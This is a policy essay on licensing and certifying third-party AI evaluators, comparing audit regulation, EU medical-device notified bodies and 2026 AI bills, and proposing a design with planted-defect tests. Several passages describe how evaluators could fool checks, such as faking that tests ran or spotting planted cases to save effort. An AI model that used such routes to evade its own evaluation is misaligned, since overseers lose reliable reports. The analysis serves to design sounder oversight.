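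Outsiders have even less information for judging the board's enforcement. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains that the law requires the board to keep investigations and disciplinary proceedings confidential until they are settled or otherwise final. In November 2026 the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including one for the large international firms (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). It is not yet clear what the new units will do.

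A certifier's records are therefore informative only if its strictness stays constant. The estimate that 24 inspected audits can separate a good firm from a weak one assumes this constancy. If firms can get findings removed from draft reports, a falling deficiency rate may show only that they have become better at objecting, and outsiders who can't see the drafts can't tell whether this has happened.

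### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, shows how long a very bad auditor can stay registered even when inspections work as planned. It had hundreds of small listed clients, enough to be inspected every year, and it kept signing audit opinions after the board's inspectors had found serious deficiencies in its audits.

In May 2024 the SEC accused the firm and its owner of what it called massive fraud. According to its order, at least three quarters of more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023 rested on work that broke the board's standards. Staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new. They had also recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm paid $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC barred both for life from auditing listed companies.

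The ban came forty months after the earliest filings in the order and almost eleven months after the last. In that time, nobody outside the firm could have distinguished its audit opinions from those of other firms. Inspectors read only a few audits at each visit and looked for gaps in the evidence, which are fewer when a firm invents evidence.

An AI evaluator that reran last year's tests and changed the date would look much the same on paper. Because paperwork is so easy to fake, to catch this a certifier would have to repeat part of the work itself, as the engineers in Gujarat did, or check the developer's system logs to see whether the tests had ever run.

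The delay also hurt the firm's clients. From the day of the ban, they could not use its opinions in new filings, so hundreds of companies needed a new auditor at once, and many had to have earlier years audited again. The SEC could accept this disruption because these companies were small and many other firms could take them on. It has never imposed such a ban on a Big Four firm.

### Do auditors slack off before they have to leave?

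The models of renewal predict less effort in a final term. This can be tested in Italy, which has long required listed companies to change their audit firm. An auditor served a three-year term and could be reappointed twice, so its ninth year with a client had to be its last.

*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, a 2015 article by Mara Cameran and three co-authors, uses records of the hours that Italian auditors worked. Departing auditors did not cut their hours in the final year but charged about 7% more than normal, which Cameran and her co-authors interpret as opportunism. New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less, but they more than recovered the discount later. Clients' reported profits were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years.

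This does not refute the prediction, because the auditor was leaving a client, not the profession, and so was not in a true final term.

A second Italian study, by Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016), found that auditors were more cautious in the last of their three terms. By then an auditor no longer hoped to be reappointed, so it had less reason to accept the figures the client preferred. The result depends on treating cautious accounts as a sign of a good audit, which is a common but disputable assumption in this research.

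These findings are consistent if the effect of renewal depends on who grants it. The prospect of another term encourages good work when a certifier that wants accurate verdicts decides, but encourages leniency when the evaluated company decides. A fixed end date can help in the second case. Rotating AI evaluators between developers while one certifier keeps a record of all their work would combine fixed terms with an incentive to do good work.

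Rotation means losing the auditor's familiarity with each client. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, adds that a new audit firm may stick to its predecessor's main concerns because new engagements are so demanding, which would limit the benefit of a fresh look. The loss of familiarity could be a much larger problem for an evaluator that gets a week with an unfamiliar AI system than for an auditor that has a year.

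### Making every certifier apply again

American auditors never have to renew their registration. The EU has come closest to re-certifying a whole profession, with its notified bodies. These are private organisations, designated by national governments, whose approval most medical devices of more than minimal risk need before sale. A manufacturer can hire a notified body in any member state, so it can look for a lenient one.

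In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that the breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Roughly 300,000 or more women worldwide had received them. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times in about ten years, announcing every visit in advance. PIP hid the industrial silicone before TÜV Rheinland's inspectors arrived.

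Two years later, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* effectively ran a planted-defect test. They invented a hip implant, wrote a dossier for it modelled on a type of implant that had poisoned patients with metal, and offered it to notified bodies around Europe. At least one was willing to approve it.

From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other EU countries joined each national authority when it assessed a notified body, so that a lenient government could no longer shield its own notified bodies. Notified bodies also had to start making unannounced visits to manufacturers. A 2017 EU law then cancelled all existing designations after a transition period. Every notified body that wanted to continue had to apply again and meet stricter requirements for staff and independence.

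| Date | Notified bodies for medical devices |
|---|---|
| 2012 | About 80 |
| 2017, before the new law took effect | Slightly under 60 |
| Late 2022, designated under the new law | 36 |
| 2025, designated under the new law | About 50 |

The number of notified bodies fell by roughly a quarter before any of them had to reapply, as authorities restricted some and others gave up or merged. Many of the departures were voluntary, as with the small American auditors. The figures don't prove that the worst bodies left, because a small, competent body with a narrow speciality might also have found the new procedure too expensive.

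It is even harder to tell whether devices became safer. The same law required more clinical evidence from manufacturers, so any improvement could come from that requirement rather than from better notified bodies. Faulty implants can also take a decade to fail, so a change in safety could take years to appear.

The capacity shortage was obvious much sooner. The first notified body received its new designation in January 2019, twenty months after the law passed, and each had to review thousands of devices again under the new rules. The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Manufacturers warned that they would withdraw devices, including some that hospitals could not replace.

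In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, because it had found that enforcing the strict rule it had announced would hurt patients. Manufacturers that had hurried to comply gained little over those that had waited.

Much of this came from making everyone reapply at once while also giving them more work. A certifier that renewed a fifth of its evaluators each year would still examine all of them within five years, and it could stop or slow down if too few passed. It could also let evaluators that applied on time keep working until it decided.

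The 2017 law required authorities to reassess each notified body completely three years after its designation and every four years after that. Before the first of these reassessments had properly begun, the Commission changed both intervals to five years because the assessors and the notified bodies were too busy.

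## Certification schemes for AI evaluators, checked against the theory

Three US states passed laws on third-party AI evaluators in 2026, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to license them. Officials have not yet written most of the detailed rules, and no agency has certified an evaluator under any of these measures.

The theory and the experience of other industries suggest four tests for a certification scheme. The certifier needs a record that lets it tell good evaluators from bad ones. Evaluators have to believe they will lose their certificates for poor work. Replacement evaluators have to be available, or the certifier will hesitate to remove anyone. The developers being evaluated must not be able to decide which evaluators stay in business.

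| Scheme | Who admits evaluators | For how long | What ends it | Who pays the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | State agency, on registration | No fixed term, but a yearly fee | A breach of the law, after a chance to put it right | Usually the audited company |
| California SB 813 | State agency, on application | No fixed term | Procedures due by January 2028 | The assessed company may |
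| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | One yearly audit at a time | The developer hires someone else | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | A Commerce Department official | No fixed term | Mandatory revocation on certain findings | The developer |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | National authorities | No fixed term | The authority withdraws the designation | The system's provider |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | National accreditation bodies | Up to five years | The accreditation body withdraws accreditation | The certified company |

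### California's register of auditors

California enacted two connected laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a register that AI auditors must join, and SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

From January 1, 2029, the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids anyone to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. It must also explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not include an examination, so an incompetent firm could fill in the form as easily as a competent one.

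A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably leaves out much of AI evaluators' best-known work, such as testing whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

The agency will learn about auditors' work mainly from complaints. An auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law does not require it to send the agency a copy or publish it. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors are not allowed to punish employees who do. Complaints could expose an auditor that reports tests it never ran, as BF Borgers recorded planning meetings that never happened, because its staff would know. They are much less likely to expose an incompetent team, whose members may believe they did a good job.

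Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to contest the removal or "cure" the problem. This protects auditors from unfair removal but could weaken the threat of removal. If curing a problem meant only doing the skipped work late, an evaluator in the running example would save 0.6 by coasting if nobody complained and lose that saving if somebody did, so it would never do worse than an evaluator that had worked from the start. The agency could prevent this by refusing to let auditors cure deliberate or repeated violations.

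If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. The agency would therefore have to rely on the board to pursue large accounting firms, which may be the hardest auditors to replace.

The rules against capture also became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final law bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way.

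### California's independent verification organisations

SB 813 requires more of evaluators. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose. The law does not require a practical test of skill, though the agency could apparently add one to its criteria.

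An early draft of SB 813 had the state's attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. The final law sets no term, so an IVO keeps its designation until the agency suspends or terminates it. The agency must regularly review its own criteria, but it does not have to reconsider each IVO.

Without a renewal date, an evaluator's certificate stays in force when the agency does nothing, instead of lapsing. An understaffed agency could easily go without ever opening a termination case, much as the SEC appears never to have revoked a rating agency's registration for inaccurate ratings. The agency may be able to restore fixed terms when it writes its procedures, and the theory gives it good reason to try.

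The procedures for suspension and termination must take account of six things:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- serious misstatements in applications, reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The agency could treat a record of missed defects as a reason to doubt an IVO's competence, although the list doesn't mention it. The agency would first have to find out about the misses. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but they don't have to include any results. The reports only have to cover their methods, changes in their funding and governance, and changes to the information in their applications.

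An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Apollo Research applies the same safeguard to itself. In both cases the safeguard leaves a gap, because the company can hire a different evaluator next time.

The designation may not be worth much, because no company has to hire an IVO. The early draft gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but does not settle the case. In the running example with a two-term limit, competent newcomers work only if a second certificate is worth at least 6.7 to them, even when the certifier learns the truth about every case. If developers see little use for IVOs, the threat of losing the designation will be weak.

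The final law is also less ambitious than a version the legislature considered in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes that version, which would have created a seven-member commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have expertise in every field that uses AI. The enacted law instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An expert group was also due to advise California in November 2026.

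### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois law creates work for AI auditors but does not certify them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly third-party audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

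Auditors must have appropriate expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The developer chooses its auditor, and no agency approves auditors in advance or can strike them off. Because there are few accepted standards for auditing AI, a developer will have considerable freedom to decide what counts as expertise.

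The audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

State officials can read the audit reports, but developers must publish only a high-level summary of the findings. Each report must name everyone who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature. If Illinois later introduces licensing, it could use these names to track auditors who change firms. In Japan, many of ChuoAoyama's staff kept auditing the same clients after the firm closed.

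Virginia's HB 797, as introduced in January, would have had the state's technology agency license independent verification organizations (IVOs) with help from an advisory board, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). The version that became law in April only directs a legislative commission to study the subject and recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

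### Federal licences and mandatory revocation

The most detailed American proposal began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Under the draft, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed IVOs and could have suspended or revoked their licences. Obernolte and Trahan then split the package into separate bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill on severe risks, on July 23 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

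The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with technical change. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A good plan is still weak evidence of skill, since an incompetent team could hire someone to write one.

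Only "very large" developers would have to retain an IVO. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would need at most a yearly compliance audit, which would not require a licensed auditor.

The licensing provisions set no expiry date, but they do require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence in several situations, including when:

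- the IVO's plan was misleading, or the IVO seriously departed from it
- the IVO has lost its independence from the industry
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- a model it verified does not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level

In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

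The bill's rule tries to supply the commitment that voters lack. It is a strict rule, and in the running example a strict rule did less well for a proven evaluator than one that usually forgave a miss. In practice it would probably produce even less discipline, because an official must first decide whether the model met the bill's standard. The bill considers a risk "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. An official who did not want to lose an important IVO could therefore decide that the model met the standard.

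The exception may also encourage exaggeration. An IVO that listed every conceivable weakness and recommended a remedy for each would be well protected if anything went wrong, and the bill has no matching penalty for false alarms. Credit rating agencies became more prone to needless warnings after Dodd-Frank increased the penalties for overly generous ratings. The developer that hired the IVO would also put pressure on it to understate weaknesses, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

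Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This should stop IVOs from all refusing to work at once, as the rating agencies did in 2010. But a careless IVO would have almost nothing to fear except losing its licence.

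### What the federal record would show

IVOs would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then publish a redacted copy. This is a much better record than California's, but it would grow slowly. If six companies qualified as very large, IVOs would write twelve regular reports a year. At that rate, a certifier that relied on accidents would need about 24 years to collect the roughly 290 evaluations it takes to recognise a competent evaluator, even if one IVO wrote every report.

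The Under Secretary could speed this up by ordering extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, a power similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. Suppose each of three IVOs had two clients and so wrote four reports a year. Screening would take about two and a half years if checkers known to be competent repeated every report, and about ten years if they repeated one in four.

The developer would still choose and retain the IVO. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and funding, but its licensing provisions don't prevent a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a lenient one. An IVO with two equal clients would profit more from honesty only if a lenient verdict had at least a 56% chance of being exposed.

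The bill handles the supply of evaluators more carefully than the EU did with medical devices. Developers would have a year to comply after the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence, and an IVO could hire specialist subcontractors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which could reveal a shortage but not fix it.

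*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for establishing the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions while giving the office a long list of duties. The licensing rules would be due within 180 days of enactment.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It was still in committee in late November. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new auditing obligations on frontier developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one of its targets. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have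 to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what they will do about AI.

### The White House accord and the European Union

The accord that President Trump presented in September 2026 created demand for evaluators almost at once, as OpenAI's agreements in November show. The accord is voluntary, and its six signatories choose their own evaluators. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to keep their clients happy, and they have no certificate that could be revoked.

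The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies, as its medical device law does. Once that part of the Act applies, these bodies will assess certain high-risk systems, mainly some that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. National authorities designate the bodies and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the European Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. As with medical devices, the company that makes the system can choose which body assesses it.

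Most developers of advanced general-purpose models will not need a notified body to assess their models. Instead, the EU's 2025 code of practice commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A developer does not need independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. The code describes the qualifications evaluators should have, but no public body certifies the evaluators.

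The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Because the Commission appoints them, a developer could not drop them for an unwelcome verdict. If the Commission used this power regularly and kept a record of each expert's work, it could in effect become a certifier of evaluators.

### Standards and accreditation

Private standards already provide one form of periodic renewal. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. National accreditation bodies decide which organisations meet such requirements. Under the general rules for accreditation, these bodies must reassess each organisation at least every five years, with other checks in between, and they sometimes watch auditors carry out an audit. This shows effort fairly directly, although auditors will try harder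 when they are being watched.

The standard covers audits of management systems, which check, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and keeps proper records. An auditor could be excellent at this without knowing how to elicit a dangerous ability from a model. A certifier could borrow the accreditation procedure, but it would need other evidence of skill in testing models.

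The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard closer to their daily work. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, which evaluators can cite when a developer offers them too little time or demands control over what they publish. The standard could also help certifiers, because a poor evaluation is stronger evidence of incompetence if the evaluator had proper access. But it covers the conditions of an evaluation more than the evaluators' skill, and an industry group may be reluctant to expel its own members.

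Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body would fill part of this gap and would resemble the American board that inspects financial auditors. It would need the right to read evaluators' logs and repeat some of their tests.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, quoted in the California committee's analysis, also recommends that governments consider licensing evaluators and provide public or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would generally be free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information. Pooled funding removes the direct threat of losing a fee, but if developers still choose their evaluators, a strict evaluator could go unchosen and lose its share of the pool.

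| Scheme | Record good enough to screen | Credible threat of removal | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No, mostly complaints | Weak | Easy entry, but unknown quality |
| California SB 813 | Depends on rules due by 2028 | Weak without a renewal date | Too early to tell |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reports that officials can read, but nobody scores | None | Anyone a developer considers qualified |
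| FRONTIER Act | Promising, but slow to build up | Strong on paper | Uncertain, with a yearly check |
| White House accord | No | None | A few dozen organisations |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Depends on each national authority | Fairly strong on paper | Too early to tell |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | For management systems only | Fairly strong | Probably plenty |

All seven schemes fail the fourth test because the evaluated company chooses which evaluator to hire, even if a public or accrediting body controls the certificate. A certified evaluator without clients goes out of business, so a developer can end an evaluator's career sooner than most of these certifiers could.

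### Should evaluators compete?

Many of these schemes draw on an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

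Andrew Freedman's group Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. Fathom argues that perfect rules will not work once frozen in place, and proposes a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The government would set one public standard and revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. This argument has force for AI evaluation because tests can go out of date within months.

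Keller Scholl objects that verifiers would compete to please developers, as credit rating agencies competed to please issuers, because any punishment could be a decade away.

That delay greatly weakens the threat of losing a licence. With a 10% chance of exposure, the evaluator in the earlier example needed 12 equal clients for honesty to pay, assuming exposure would end its business the following year. If that would happen only after ten years, it would need 29. There are six major developers, so no evaluator could have that many equally important clients.

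Freedman's case therefore depends on how quickly real-world outcomes appear. For common failures, such as chatbots that give customers false information, a government might see hundreds of cases a year, and competition between licensed verifiers could work well. Catastrophes may never happen, so a poor verifier could keep its licence for years through luck, and the first clear evidence against it might be a disaster.

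The two positions are easier to reconcile if the certifier plants defects and scores verifiers on whether they find them. A verifier would then learn within months that poor work had lost it points. The certifier could give more work to the most accurate verifiers and let them all use whatever methods they liked, which would preserve the innovation that Freedman wants. Scholl's criticism would still apply if developers chose which verifiers got more work.

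### A worked design

The following design combines planted cases, staggered terms, assigned evaluators and pooled fees. It covers one kind of risk, such as hacking, for six developers that each release five major models a year. The success rates come from the running example, and the other numbers are invented.

- Nine evaluators hold three-year certificates, and three of the certificates expire each year.
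- The certifier assigns an evaluator to each of the 30 models by lottery. Evaluators with better records get more entries, and a developer can object only to a specific conflict of interest.
- Developers pay into a common fund, which pays a fixed fee for each evaluation whatever the verdict.
- Each evaluator also receives four planted cases a year. Three have a serious defect and one is sound.
- All models, real and planted, reach evaluators through the same secure system, without the developer's name.
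- To renew its certificate, an evaluator must find at least seven of its nine planted defects. It also fails if it reports serious defects in all three of the sound models.

The chances of finding at least seven defects are as follows.

| Evaluator | Chance of finding seven or more |
|---|---|
| Competent and works | 95% |
| Competent but coasts | 74% |
| Incompetent | 0.4% |

The rule screens evaluators well and also gives them a reason to put in effort. Suppose a certificate is worth 10 a year, effort costs 0.6 a year and the discount factor is 0.9. Three years of effort then cost about 1.6 in today's terms. That effort raises the chance of renewal by 21 percentage points, and the next certificate is worth almost 20 today, so the expected gain is about 4, which is more than the effort costs.

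A lower standard would fail fewer competent evaluators but give them less reason to work. If six finds were enough, 99% of competent evaluators that worked would pass, but so would 91% of those that coasted. The gain from working would fall to about 1.5, slightly less than the cost of working, unless the evaluator also cared about later renewals.

Three years is a long time to leave an incompetent newcomer certified. The certifier could end the certificate after one year if the newcomer found at most one of its first three planted defects. This would remove 78% of incompetent newcomers early, along with 3% of competent ones that did the work.

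The legislature should write the cut-off into the law, because the certifier will be tempted to depart from it. An evaluator that began at even odds and finds exactly six defects has a 68% chance of being competent, compared with 50% for a new applicant, so the certifier would often prefer to make an exception. Evaluators that expected exceptions would have less reason to work. The rule already allows two misses, so it does not punish an evaluator for one unlucky miss.

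Staggered terms limit the damage when several evaluators fail together. If all three evaluators up for renewal in one year lost their certificates and nobody replaced them, the other six would each have to do 50% more real evaluations, which would be hard but possible.

Because the certifier assigns the work, an evaluator would not lose the next contract by giving an honest verdict. The developer could still offer jobs to the evaluator's staff, so the law should restore the twelve-month ban that California dropped.

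### What the design would cost

Evaluating an advanced model is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. If each evaluation costs $500,000, including staff and computing, the yearly budget might look like this.

| Item | Cost per year |
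|---|---|
| 30 real evaluations | $15 million |
| 36 planted evaluations | $18 million |
| Building 18 planted cases, each used twice | $9 million |
| The certifier's staff and secure computers | $6 million |
| Total | $48 million |

The planted cases would cost almost twice as much as the real evaluations. Each of the six developers would pay $8 million a year instead of the $2.5 million its own evaluations cost.

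In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Covering all four in this way would cost each developer about $32 million a year, roughly 1% of the AI spending that qualifies a company as very large under the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers could afford it, but smaller ones might need a lower rate.

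Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Nine evaluators in each of four areas makes 36 places, and the whole field has a few dozen organisations. Some could work in more than one area, but the planted cases would take up more than half of their time. The design would also remove about one in twenty competent, hard-working evaluators at each renewal through bad luck. A certifier could start with five or six evaluators per area, but each would then be harder to replace.

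Evaluators testing an anonymous model would lose some benefits of working closely with a developer. They could not read internal messages, question staff or notice problems that arise long before a model is finished, as an embedded evaluator can. Reviews of a company's safety practices would need a separate scheme, in which inspectors read evaluators' files and repeat part of their work.

The secure system would hold unreleased models from six rival companies, which would make it an obvious target for spies and thieves. The disguise would also be imperfect, because evaluators might recognise a real model from its style or from news of a coming launch. If they learned to tell real models from planted cases, competent evaluators could save their effort for the planted cases and still earn renewal.

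California's agency could probably add planted tests to its criteria under SB 813, but the law gives it no power to assign evaluators or to make developers pay into a fund. Those powers would need new legislation. A cautious certifier could begin with tests for hacking, where it can prove that a planted flaw is real by exploiting it, and leave tests for sabotage or deception until researchers know how to build convincing cases.
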